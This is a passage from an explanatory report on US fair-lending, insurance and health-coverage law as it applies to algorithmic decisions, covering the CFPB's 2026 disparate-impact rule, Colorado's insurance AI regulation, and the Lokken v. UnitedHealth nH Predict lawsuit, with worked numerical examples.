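The rule also restricts lenders that want to narrow gaps between groups. Special purpose credit programmes let a lender reserve loans for a disadvantaged group, and Upstart had proposed one to reduce its disparities. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programmes.

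### Where the test survives

The Bureau's change does not affect the Fair Housing Act, so people can still bring disparate impact claims over mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate impact regulation, but the Supreme Court's 2015 decision rests on the statute, which the department cannot change. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the largest effects will probably be in credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some small business credit. The model that Upstart's monitor tested and the one in the fintech audit described earlier were both used for loans of this kind.

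State law fills part of the gap. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong credit discrimination statutes, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that disparate impact may violate state law. Some industry commenters told the Bureau that lenders would have to keep testing because of these state laws. A national lender may well find it cheaper to run one testing programme than a separate one for each state, but a lender that operates only in states without such laws has less reason to test its car loans.

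An applicant could still argue in federal court that the credit statute permits the claim, since judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a law. The applicant would have to persuade the judge that the Bureau's reading is wrong.

Two lawsuits ask courts to strike down the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) began the first on 27 May in Washington, DC. One co-plaintiff, the statistics firm BLDS, worked on the Upstart monitoring team, and Relman Colfax is among the firms representing the plaintiffs. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case and that written arguments run until 12 January 2027, so the rule is in force for now. It adds that the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may side with the Bureau.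 Rouzer reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit on 29 October in a federal court in Massachusetts.

### Unfairness law as a substitute

Lenders must also obey consumer protection laws against "unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts or practices". An act is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A rejected applicant could argue that the refusal injured her, that she could not avoid the injury because she cannot change her race, and that a fairer model would have cost the lender little.

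*Algorithmic UDAP* compares this test with disparate impact on three public datasets: US incomes from the 1994 census, German credit records and Boston mortgage applications. For each dataset, the researchers trained hundreds of models and kept between 250 and 464 of the more accurate ones. They then picked one as the current model and asked which of the others each doctrine would accept as a replacement. For disparate impact, they accepted any model that narrowed the gap and lost no more than a fixed amount of accuracy, up to 2 per cent. For unfairness, they accepted any loss of accuracy if the gap narrowed enough in return. Different versions of this test required the gap to narrow by between one and four points for each point of accuracy lost.

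The two rules picked different models. On the German data, some models almost eliminated the gap between men and women but lost 4.5 per cent of accuracy. The unfairness rule could allow that trade, but a disparate impact rule that capped the loss of accuracy at 2 per cent could not. On the income data, one model cut the racial gap by only 0.75 points while losing no more than 1 per cent of accuracy. The looser disparate impact limits allowed it, but every version of the unfairness rule rejected it. The researchers chose these formulas themselves, and no court has adopted them, so the simulations are best read as showing that the doctrines could diverge. In a case like Upstart's, the unfairness rule might avoid the argument over margins of error, because it weighs the loss of accuracy against the reduction in the gap.

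The federal ban on unfair practices has poor prospects as a tool against discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission first used it that way in 2022, in a case against the car dealer Passport Automotive Group. The CFPB tried to add discrimination to its own guidance on unfair practices the same year, but a court threw the change out in 2023, and the Bureau dropped its appeal in 2025. Every state has a similar consumer protection law, but seven exempt most lenders. State attorneys general can also enforce the federal ban against financial firms.

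States can also act against disparate impact. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a company that refinances student loans. The state alleged that Earnest's automated model scored applicants partly on the default rate of everyone who had borrowed to attend their college, so two graduates with the same income and debts could get different scores. It said this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. It also alleged that Earnest had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and had not tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest agreed to test them and to set up written controls on how it uses them. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether using the college default rate had a business justification. The remedy was simpler than in Upstart's case because the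 state could point to a single variable that a lender can delete.

### Where approval rates mislead

A ratio of 0.70 does not show what caused the gap. Black applicants may on average have lower incomes or more debt, perhaps because of discrimination elsewhere, the lender's records may be less accurate for them, or the model may contain a mistake. Upstart attributed its own gap to "decades of racial inequities, including credit scores", according to *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* in National Mortgage News. The second and third steps of the test are partly meant to separate these explanations, but they test whether a model is useful and replaceable, so a lender can pass or fail without anyone learning why the gap arose.

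The ratio also depends on who applies. Suppose 300 of the 580 Black applicants whom the lender refused had never applied, because it advertised elsewhere or its staff discouraged them. The lender would then have approved 420 of 700, or 60 per cent, and the ratio would be 1.00 even though it had made no more loans. The credit regulation used to address some of this separately, by forbidding "acts or practices" that discourage people from applying because of race or another protected trait. The 2026 rule limits that ban to statements and images, and says that encouraging one group does not count as discouraging another.

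Nobody knows whether the people the lender refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the lender's own past decisions determine which outcomes it can observe. The third step of the test is therefore less certain than it appears in the table. The alternative model approves at least 80 people whom the current model refuses, so their part of the 7.5 per cent default rate is a forecast. If they default more often than forecast, the lender loses more than 2 per cent of its profit, and if they default less often, the switch may cost nothing. A lender could find out by lending to a random sample of people it would normally refuse. At a default chance of 16 per cent, it would expect to lose $136 per loan, or about $68,000 on a sample of 500. Tracking whether refused applicants repay other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did for mortgages, costs less but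 works only for applicants who have other debts.

Disparities are also harder to detect in small groups. Suppose 24 Native Americans apply and the lender approves 10 of them. Their approval rate is about 42 per cent, the same as for Black applicants in the example, and the ratio is 0.69. But with so few applicants, a gap that wide would arise by chance more than one time in twenty if the lender's model treated everyone alike, so a tester using the usual statistical cut-off would record no significant disparity. A small lender might never receive enough applications from some groups for the test to find one.

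Some harms don't change the ratio because they affect every group equally. For example, the earlier model trained only on years when jobs were plentiful could approve bad loans at the same rate in every group.

The test also comes late. A careful lender will run a new model on last year's applications before using it, but a legal claim requires a practice that has already affected people. On a three-year loan, the full repayment record that would help show whether the gap was justified isn't available for another three years.

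## Colorado's insurance law: data sources, governance and testing in one statute

Disparate impact claims usually begin after a lender has turned people away, but Colorado wanted insurers to look for unequal results themselves and report to the state. Its *Senate Bill 21-169*, which became law in July 2021, combines rules on inputs, process and outcomes. The main duties apply to insurers that use certain kinds of data. They must run a documented system for managing the risks of those data and test whether the data lead to unfair discrimination. The rules on data and risk management are in force, but Colorado has never adopted the test.

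The law is separate from the state's general AI Act of 2024. It covers marketing, underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms), pricing, claims, and health insurers' reviews of whether a patient needs a treatment. It leaves out title insurance and most insurance for businesses.

### The data that trigger the law

Insurers sort customers by risk, so a life insurer asks about age, smoking and family illness to help predict when someone will die. Colorado's law targets external consumer data, which insurers use to supplement traditional underwriting or to draw conclusions about someone's lifestyle. The statute's examples include credit scores, social media habits, purchases, home ownership, education and court records. The legislature said that these sources vary greatly in accuracy and that there may not be a good enough reason to use some models in insurance.

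Colorado insurers may still use credit scores, whereas US lenders may not consider race at all. Using the scores triggers legal duties, much as training a model above California's compute threshold does.

The law forbids unfair discrimination by race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression. Its definition does not mention intent. An insurer discriminates unfairly if it uses external data that correlate with one of these traits, this leaves people with that trait disproportionately worse off, and the difference is larger than losses and costs reasonably explain.

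Suppose a car insurer's use of credit scores makes premiums 20 per cent higher on average for Black drivers than for white drivers. If Black drivers' claims also cost the insurer 20 per cent more, the statute would probably allow the difference. If their claims cost only 5 per cent more, most of the difference would be hard to defend.

### What Regulation 10-1-1 makes an insurer do

The statute left the details to the state's insurance commissioner, who writes rules for each type of insurance after meeting with the industry and consumer groups. Regulation 10-1-1 has applied to life insurers since 14 November 2023. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended it to insurers of private cars and health insurers from 15 October 2025.

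An insurer that uses external data must first write down the principles it will follow. Its board, or a committee of the board, oversees the system, and senior managers are accountable for it. A group from departments such as legal, underwriting, data science and customer service governs the data and models. The insurer keeps an inventory of every external data source, algorithm and model, with version numbers, purposes and outputs, and explains any material change. It monitors whether its models become less accurate over time. It also records how it chooses vendors and remains responsible for what they supply. It must give customers who complain about a decision enough information to do something about it. The insurer reviews the whole system once a year.

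Health insurers must also have a doctor or other care provider, acting on their behalf, take final responsibility when external data or a model that uses them informs a decision to refuse or change a request for treatment.

These requirements probably changed what some insurers do. Before writing the regulation, the Division surveyed ten insurers. Jason Lapham, its policy director for AI, said in Government Technology's *Colorado Aims to Prevent AI-Driven Discrimination in Insurance* (2023) that some had "fairly little to no governance" of external data or AI tools, while others had well-developed systems.

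Car and health insurers had to file a progress report by 1 December 2025. Since 1 July 2026 the Division has been able to demand any of their documents, and they must file a compliance report each year. The report can be at most ten pages long, and a company officer must either sign it to confirm compliance or submit a plan to fix any failures. Life insurers have had to do the same since December 2024. An insurer that uses no external data only has to file a signed statement saying so each year. Penalties for breaking the regulation include fines and loss of licence.

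The regulation is narrower than the statute because it requires insurers to look only for racial discrimination. Milliman's *Protecting consumers* (2024), an article by an actuarial consulting firm, explains that the Division has focused on race and ethnicity because a statistical method exists for estimating them from names and addresses. No similar method exists for disability or sexual orientation, and an insurer can comply without checking how its models treat disabled customers.

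### Putting a fictional life insurer through the draft test

Suppose a life insurer buys a "lifestyle score" that a vendor calculates from people's credit records and purchases, and uses it to help decide whom to insure. The insurer complies fully with Regulation 10-1-1. Its inventory lists the score with its version and purpose, a board committee reviews it, the vendor has answered a long questionnaire, and an officer has signed the ten-page report. None of this shows how often the insurer approves Hispanic applicants.

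The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, released for comment in September 2023, would have required an insurer to test its results by race. The insurer would first estimate each applicant's race from first name, surname and address, with a variant of the method used to test lenders, and place the applicants in four groups: Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and white. Suppose it classes 4,000 applicants as white and 1,000 as Hispanic, with these results.

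| | White applicants | Hispanic applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 2,400, of whom 92% approved | 800, of whom 86% approved |
| 50 or over | 1,600, of whom 76% approved | 200, of whom 70% approved |
| All ages | 85.6% approved | 82.8% approved |

The overall gap is only 2.8 percentage points, but the Hispanic applicants are younger, and the insurer approves younger people more often. Among applicants of similar age, the gap is 6 points.

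The draft makes such comparisons with a regression, which estimates how much each factor changes a result when the others stay the same. The insurer may hold five factors constant: the type of policy, the amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. If only age matters here, the estimated gap is about 6 points.

The insurer can stop at this stage if the gap is not statistically significant by the usual one-in-twenty standard or is below five percentage points. With 5,000 applicants, chance would almost never produce a 6-point gap, so the insurer must look for the variables behind it.

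The insurer fits a model to its approval decisions twice, first using all its external and traditional variables, then adding estimated race. Suppose the weight on the lifestyle score falls from 0.40 to 0.31 when race is added. This suggests that the score was partly standing in for race. Under the draft, any difference in an external variable's weight makes that variable unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer must immediately take steps to fix the problem and test whether they worked. It could, for example, drop the score or buy a different one.

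The insurer runs a similar regression on the premium per $1,000 of cover. It must examine its variables if a group's premiums differ from white customers' by a statistically significant amount and are at least 5 per cent higher than the average for all policies.

The weakest part of the draft is the comparison of weights. The approval and price gaps matter only if they reach a cut-off, but the weights have no margin, so even a change from 0.400 to 0.399 would make the score fail. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) told the Division that adding a variable to a regression often changes the weights on the others, because the regression estimates them all together.

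The Academy also asked why the five factors held constant leave out health history. If diabetes were more common among the Hispanic applicants and explained the whole 6-point gap, the insurer would still have to examine its variables. It would include health history at that stage, but a tiny shift in the weight on the lifestyle score would be enough to fail the test, even though the score had not caused the gap.

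### Three years without a testing rule

The first test reports were due in April 2024 under the draft, but it never became a rule. The life insurers' trade association offered its own version in June 2024, according to *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025). The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) liked that version's more flexible approach to estimating race but doubted that Colorado produces enough life insurance applications for a regression to give significant results. By April 2025 the Division was also designing a request for car insurers' data, to help it write a test for them.

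Insurers had asked how they could describe a test that did not exist. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing their testing in their reports for December 2024 and December 2025, and told them to expect the requirement after that. The Division reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026. According to *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a summary by the compliance firm ResourcePro, the exemption now also covers car and health insurers and lasts until the Division adopts a testing rule for each type of insurance. There was no sign of such a rule in early December 2026.

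A 2025 amendment made the delay in setting testing requirements more important. The original regulation, which appears alongside the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources*, told life insurers to remedy unfair discrimination "if detected". The amended text covers only discrimination that insurers detect through the Division's own testing requirements, and the Division has not set any. An insurer that finds discrimination by its own methods therefore has no clear duty under the regulation to remedy it.

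The statute still bans unfair discrimination, and the commissioner can investigate any insurer's models. But until the state settles how to measure a gap, an insurer could dispute whether it is unfair.

### Failures that each part would miss

The data trigger does little about traditional factors. Under the draft test, these include prescription records, driving offences, adult felony convictions, and applicants' self-reported income and assets. An insurer would put them in the regressions, but only a change in the weight on an external variable would count against it. If felony convictions caused the whole gap, the insurer would not have to change anything.

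The same fact may also count as external or traditional data, depending on how the insurer gets it. An insurer that buys data on home ownership is using external data, but one that asks about it on the application form could argue that the answer is traditional, because the draft puts applicants' answers in that category. The distinction is even less clear in car insurance. Milliman reports that car insurers have long used traffic violations and where a customer keeps the car, and that industry groups want these to count as traditional. The amended regulation lists "locations" as external data and does not define traditional factors.

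An insurer can avoid the question by giving up external data. It then files its yearly statement, whatever gaps its traditional factors produce.

The governance system can miss unequal approvals even when an insurer's records are complete, as the fictional life insurer showed. The public would also find it hard to discover the problem, because the statute treats what insurers give the Division as trade secrets. Customers cannot obtain these documents through a public records request or a subpoena, or use them in a private lawsuit, so a customer who suspects discrimination has to build a case without the insurer's report. The commissioner may, however, publish combined or anonymous figures.

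The draft test would miss some gaps even with perfect data on race. It adds each year's applications to all those since the insurer first used external data. Suppose the gap in approvals is 3 points for four years, then a new model raises it to 9 in the fifth. If the number of applications is the same each year, the combined gap is 4.2 points and the insurer passes.

The price comparison has a similar weakness, because the average for all policies includes the group the insurer is testing. If white customers pay $1.92 per $1,000 of cover and an equal number of Hispanic customers pay $2.08, the average is $2.00. Hispanic customers pay 4 per cent more than the average, which is below the cut-off, but 8 per cent more than white customers.

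Small insurers could pass despite large gaps because chance could explain a wide gap in a small group, as with the 24 Native American loan applicants.

The estimates of race add further uncertainty. The Academy warned that the result could depend on whether an insurer uses census data from 2010 or 2020, and on whether it assigns each person to one racial group or divides them among groups by probability. The draft leaves that choice open, so two insurers with identical customers and prices could get different results.

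### Whether prices that follow risk are fair

Many insurers object to any general test for differences between groups. Nat Shapo, a lawyer and former insurance regulator, makes their case in full in *Principles of State Insurance Unfair Discrimination Law* (2020). He starts from the fact that insurers have to treat people differently. They cannot measure how well each customer drives, so they sort customers into classes by age, driving record and other facts that predict claims. Since the 1940s, state laws have required that rates not be "unfairly discriminatory". Courts have generally taken this to mean that people with the same expected cost should pay the same price, a standard actuaries call actuarial fairness.

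Suppose one class of drivers costs an insurer $600 a year each and another costs $1,000. If the insurer charges everybody $800, the lower-cost drivers each pay $200 for other people's claims, and a rival that can tell the classes apart will offer them a better price. The insurer is left with the higher-cost drivers at an $800 price that does not cover their claims.

Shapo accepts that legislatures may override this standard for factors they consider socially unacceptable, as most have for race. He argues that no state insurance law goes further and condemns a neutral factor because it affects one group more. Insurers also do not have to show why a factor predicts claims. A Florida regulator tried to ban rates that used sex, marital status and school results, arguing that these do not cause accidents, but a state appeals court rejected the attempt in 1983. Shapo thinks that testing every factor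 for disparate impact would leave insurers unable to know which of their classes were legal.

Colorado's statute goes further, but it keeps much of the insurers' principle, since it allows a gap that losses and costs reasonably explain. Lapham answered similarly in 2023, saying that insurers may account for differences in risk but that "similarly situated people" should not pay more. The dispute is largely about who counts as similarly situated. A life insurer treats two people of the same age with different medical histories as different risks, but the first stage of the draft test would compare them as equals.

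Data from Washington, DC show how much a test's result can depend on what it compares. The city's insurance regulator, the Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB), collected data from car insurers for 2019 to 2021 on policies with one driver and one car, and estimated the drivers' race. According to DISB's *Report on Market Conduct Examination*, white drivers paid an average of $705 a year and Black drivers $1,031, or 1.46 times as much. After DISB accounted for age, driving record, past claims and several other factors, $271 of the $326 gap remained. Under a test like Colorado's draft, which compares prices without considering claims, these insurers would have to go on to examine their variables.

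But DISB also found that Black drivers' losses were 2.38 times as high as white drivers'. For each dollar of premium, insurers paid out about 1.6 times as much on Black drivers' claims as on white drivers'. By the insurers' standard, Black drivers were paying too little, as Black borrowers were in the audit of the lending platform. DISB had approved the rates as not unfairly discriminatory.

It still did not conclude that Black drivers drive worse, and it suggested studying whether roads and other conditions lead to more claims. It also suspected that credit-based scores and homeowner discounts explained part of the remaining gap, but had not collected data on either. It proposed a balancing test for such factors, under which an insurer could keep a factor only if its value in predicting claims outweighs its role as a proxy for race.

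In *Feedback on the Template and Requested Data for the Colorado Data Call* (2025), the American Academy of Actuaries told the Division that nobody can identify unfair discrimination from premiums without looking at losses. That objection is sound and follows from the statute's own definition, but it is a reason to improve the test rather than abandon it. Insurers hold the claims records, so a car insurer could check within a few years whether a group's higher premiums match higher claims. A life insurer selling 20-year policies would need to wait much longer, because few of its customers die in the early years.

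### The NAIC's bulletin and Connecticut's proposal

Most states that have acted on insurers' use of AI rely mainly on governance. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their work, adopted a model bulletin that each state can issue to its own insurers. The bulletin calls for a written programme for AI systems, with accountable managers, risk controls, checks on vendors and records that a regulator can inspect. It also states that existing laws on unfair discrimination apply to decisions insurers make with AI. It encourages insurers to test for bias but does not prescribe a method or a cut-off.

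The NAIC bulletin's duties apply to AI systems whether or not they use external data, so they cover a model that uses only medical records and driving offences, which Colorado's rules do not. Colorado's regulation is binding and requires annual reports signed by an officer. But as long as Colorado has no test, the fictional life insurer could satisfy both approaches without learning about its 6-point gap.

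The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) has long resisted disparate impact standards. Shapo quotes its 1990s argument to the Supreme Court that disparate impact "overthrows state laws" that allow neutral underwriting rules with a rational basis.

Some state regulators now want more than documents from insurers. Rodriguez (2026) reported on 4 December that Connecticut's proposal would require ongoing testing of AI used in underwriting and claims, and a way for insurers to stop AI systems that take unauthorised actions.

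## Suing over coverage denials: UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Colorado's rules leave the search for unfair decisions to insurers and the state, whereas a lawsuit leaves it to the customer, who may know only that the insurer refused to pay. *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023, tests how far customers can get with so little information. The case concerns Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for people entitled to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. UnitedHealth is one of the two largest of these insurers. In 2020 it bought naviHealth, the developer of nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital.

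According to the original *Class Action Complaint* (2023), nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people in a database of six million patients, then forecasts how long she will stay and when she should be discharged. Suppose an 84-year-old who lives alone breaks her hip, and 1,000 similar patients spent an average of 17 days in a nursing facility. A 17-day forecast could be very accurate on average and still be a bad rule for when to stop paying, because 400 of those patients might have needed longer. The records may also understate what patients need if some earlier stays ended because an insurer stopped paying.

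The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the forecasts in place of doctors' judgement. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022 and began physical therapy that summer. UnitedHealth paid for his nursing facility from 1 to 20 July, then told him that more days there were "not medically necessary". His family appealed without success and, they say, paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) also alleges that the company set a target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the forecast (about four hours on a 17-day stay) and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from it.

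UnitedHealth replies that the tool does not make coverage decisions. It told The Minnesota Star Tribune that its medical directors make them (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the allegations about the target and the discipline.

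### The claims that survived

The plaintiffs made seven claims under state law, and two survived. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) explains that federal Medicare standards displace state law on the same subject. To decide whether UnitedHealth acted in bad faith, the court would have had to judge whether using nH Predict was reasonable, and federal rules already govern how insurers make coverage decisions. The court dismissed the bad-faith claim for this reason, along with a claim for unjust enrichment and three under state statutes.

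The remaining claims are for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith. They survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents say that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about care, and the court can compare that promise with what the company did without ruling on Medicare's standards. The case began with harm to patients but now depends mainly on who made the decisions. Proving that nH Predict was usually wrong would not by itself win the case, and an insurer could remove much of the basis for a similar claim by rewriting its plan documents to mention software.

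UnitedHealth also argued that the patients had sued too early. Medicare provides four levels of appeal after an insurer denies coverage, and none of the plaintiffs had completed them. The court excused the plaintiffs because they alleged that the company issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that reached the later levels so that no patient could complete the process. At that stage a court takes the allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish that UnitedHealth did either.

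### Two alleged figures and the national data

The complaint alleges that nH Predict has "a 90% error rate" and that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. Wendell Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026) that the 90 per cent figure is the share of challenged denials that were reversed on appeal. UnitedHealth says this allegation appears to rest on data from the whole market. A footnote in the complaint attributes the 0.2 per cent figure to a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are separate from Medicare Advantage.

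The health policy organisation KFF has better figures, based on data that insurers file with the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers requests for approval before treatment. Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million of these requests (7.7 per cent). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least partly. The reversal rate is fairly close to the one in the complaint, but the appeal rate is almost 60 times higher.

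KFF's figures do not show what happens in nursing facilities, because CMS has not published the data by type of service. CMS is testing more detailed reporting and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. KFF's figures also cover appeals to the insurer, but a patient whose stay the insurer cuts short appeals to an outside reviewer.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that insurers refused at least one in eight standard requests in 2025 across Medicare Advantage, Medicaid managed care and the federal marketplaces. That figure excludes urgent requests, so it does not show that refusals rose from 7.7 per cent.

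UnitedHealth refused 12.8 per cent of requests for approval in 2024, the highest share among the large Medicare Advantage insurers. Elevance refused the lowest share, 4.2 per cent. But UnitedHealth received one request per member and Elevance received three, so each refused about 13 requests for every 100 members. UnitedHealth's rate may be high partly because it requires approval less often, and mainly for services it is more likely to question.

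Neither reversal rate measures how often the tool or an insurer is wrong. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, and patients appeal 115 of the refusals and win 93. If every refusal that nobody appealed was right, the insurer was wrong 9.3 per cent of the time. If they were all wrong, it was wrong 97.8 per cent of the time. The appeals alone don't establish the true rate, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. KFF adds that some reversals may only mean that the first request lacked a document.

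### How many wrong denials reach a court

The table applies the two appeal rates to a hypothetical 1,000 patients whom an insurer wrongly denies care. The table also uses two rates chosen purely for illustration: one in ten patients who lose an appeal finds a lawyer willing to sue, and one in ten of those lawsuits ends in a judgment rather than a settlement or withdrawal.

| | Rates alleged in the complaint | KFF's rates for 2024 |
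|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Never appealed | 998 | 885 |
| Appealed | 2 | 115 |
| Reversed on appeal | 1.8 | 93 |
| Still refused after appeal | 0.2 | 22 |
| Reach a lawyer who sues | 0.02 | 2.2 |
| Reach a judgment | 0.002 | 0.22 |

At the complaint's rates, a court would decide one case for every 500,000 wrong denials, and at KFF's rates, one for about every 4,500. These results depend heavily on the two invented steps, and people who are wrongly denied may appeal more often than others. But even if everyone who lost an appeal sued and obtained a judgment, only 22 of the 1,000 wrong denials would reach a judgment at KFF's rates.

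The table leaves out patients who sue after winning an appeal, such as Darlene Buckner, one of the plaintiffs. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth refused to approve her rehabilitation after open-heart surgery, and she won her appeal a day later. By then she had left the hospital and needed a new referral, and her condition worsened while she waited. Most people in her position have little reason to sue once the insurer agrees to pay.

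KFF's count of denials leaves out patients who are harmed because they expect a refusal and never request coverage. Glennette Kell, another plaintiff, says that after several refusals in the autumn of 2023 she had a second operation on her leg, and her doctor again referred her to a nursing facility. She says she went home without requesting coverage because she expected UnitedHealth to refuse.

Nationwide, patients left about 3.6 million of the 2024 refusals unchallenged. If those were wrong only a tenth as often as the appealed ones, insurers wrongly refused about 290,000 requests that nobody contested. UnitedHealth could pay damages, since it reported about $32 billion in operating earnings for 2023.

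### From one patient's appeal to the whole system

In an appeal, a reviewer decides whether one patient needed care on particular dates. Kell's outside reviewer restored her coverage on 27 September 2023, finding that ending it was not appropriate. UnitedHealth had sent another denial the day before, and on 10 October the same reviewer upheld a later denial. None of these decisions required anyone to find out what nH Predict had forecast, whether a doctor had departed from that forecast, or how many other patients had received the same answer. The reviewer could not order UnitedHealth to change its methods.

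Adding more plaintiffs does not solve the problem, because lawyers choose people with strong cases. To estimate an error rate, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of denials, and only the insurer has the records needed to draw one. If the doctors judged 120 out of 400 denials to be wrong, the estimated error rate would be 30 per cent, give or take about 4.5 points.

Discovery, in which a court makes each side hand over evidence, can provide access to some of those records. UnitedHealth wanted discovery to begin with only the named plaintiffs, but the court refused. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to do, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce its internal AI review board's documents on the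 tool and, for the staff who recommend post-hospital care, records of evaluation, pay and discipline. If UnitedHealth pressed employees to follow the forecasts, these records are the most likely to show it.

The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account but does not isolate the effect of the software, because the company also brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures.

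The court refused to make UnitedHealth hand over the tool's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines because it thought them irrelevant to a contract dispute. The plaintiffs may therefore learn whether employees had to follow nH Predict but be unable to test its accuracy.

A class action can also make it worthwhile to investigate a system when each person's claim is small, because one lawsuit represents everybody in the same position and the lawyers can spread the cost of experts and documents over all of them. A judge must first certify the class, meaning agree that the claims belong together, which is hard when patients' medical needs differ. The plaintiffs therefore base one measure of damages on the extra premium that every member supposedly paid for a plan that promised decisions by doctors. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) calls this a "price premium".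 This measure avoids thousands of disputes over individual patients, but it would not by itself compensate a family like the Lokkens for a year of nursing bills. UnitedHealth has since won permission to add a defence, the filed rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

Certification can also fail because there is no reliable way to identify who belongs in the class. Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026) reports that in March 2026 another judge of the same court refused to certify a class suing a different UnitedHealth unit over coverage of HIV prevention. The patients' expert had used billing data to infer why doctors ordered certain tests, and the judge found the method unreliable. The Lokken plaintiffs may find it easier to identify class members if naviHealth kept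 a forecast for each patient.

The court has not yet certified a class or decided whether nH Predict determined coverage. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for requesting certification and 6 December 2027 as the approximate trial-ready date. Those dates may slip, because the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs' experts more time in September and asked both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines (*Minute Entry*, 2026). Even if they don't, a trial would begin more than five years after UnitedHealth stopped paying for Lokken's care.

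### Rules on who decides

Process rules can apply before a patient loses coverage. The federal rule for Medicare Advantage requires an insurer to consider the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes when it decides whether care is necessary. Since 2024, insurers may not set approval requirements that make coverage stricter than in traditional Medicare. In February 2024, CMS told insurers that they could use software to help predict how long a patient will need care, but that the prediction alone cannot justify ending that care.

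California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further by allowing only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the relevant medical issue, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Colorado similarly requires a care provider to take final responsibility for a health insurer's refusals. Under SB 1120, software also may not base its conclusion solely on data about groups of patients, and the insurer must periodically review the software's performance. But SB 1120 probably could not protect Californians in Lokken's position, because the federal law that defeated the plaintiffs' state claims would very likely override it for Medicare Advantage plans.

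Both rules would catch an insurer that let software deny claims with no doctor involved. A doctor who signs whatever the software recommends is much harder to detect. Potter describes a separate lawsuit alleging that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to let its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, a doctor's name was on every decision. To discover that nobody had read the files, an inspector would need records of how long each review took.

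A slower reviewer can also miss many mistakes. Suppose software recommends ending coverage for 1,000 patients, and doctors agree in 950 cases. The software may have made 50 mistakes, all of which the doctors caught. Or it may have made 300, of which the doctors caught only 50, and 250 patients lost care they needed. The agreement rate is 95 per cent in both cases, and every file contains a physician's decision.

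An insurer could tell the two cases apart by giving a random sample of files to other doctors without showing them the forecast. If these doctors ended coverage for about 70 per cent of the patients, while those who saw the forecast ended it for 95 per cent, the forecast was probably swaying the reviewers. The insurer would also need to have two doctors review some of the same files to measure how much doctors ordinarily disagree. SB 1120 does not prescribe a method for reviewing software, and an insurer could try to satisfy it by reporting that its doctors agree with the tool 95 per cent of the time.

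## A duty to manage risk: Colorado's repealed AI Act and the EU's high-risk rules

California requires health insurers to review their software but leaves them to decide how. In May 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have given companies in many industries detailed rules for such reviews. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, would have applied to any AI system that was a substantial factor in a decision about someone's job, loan, home, insurance, education, health care, legal services or essential government services. The legislature replaced it in May 2026, about seven weeks before it was due to take effect.

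### What the 2024 Act would have required

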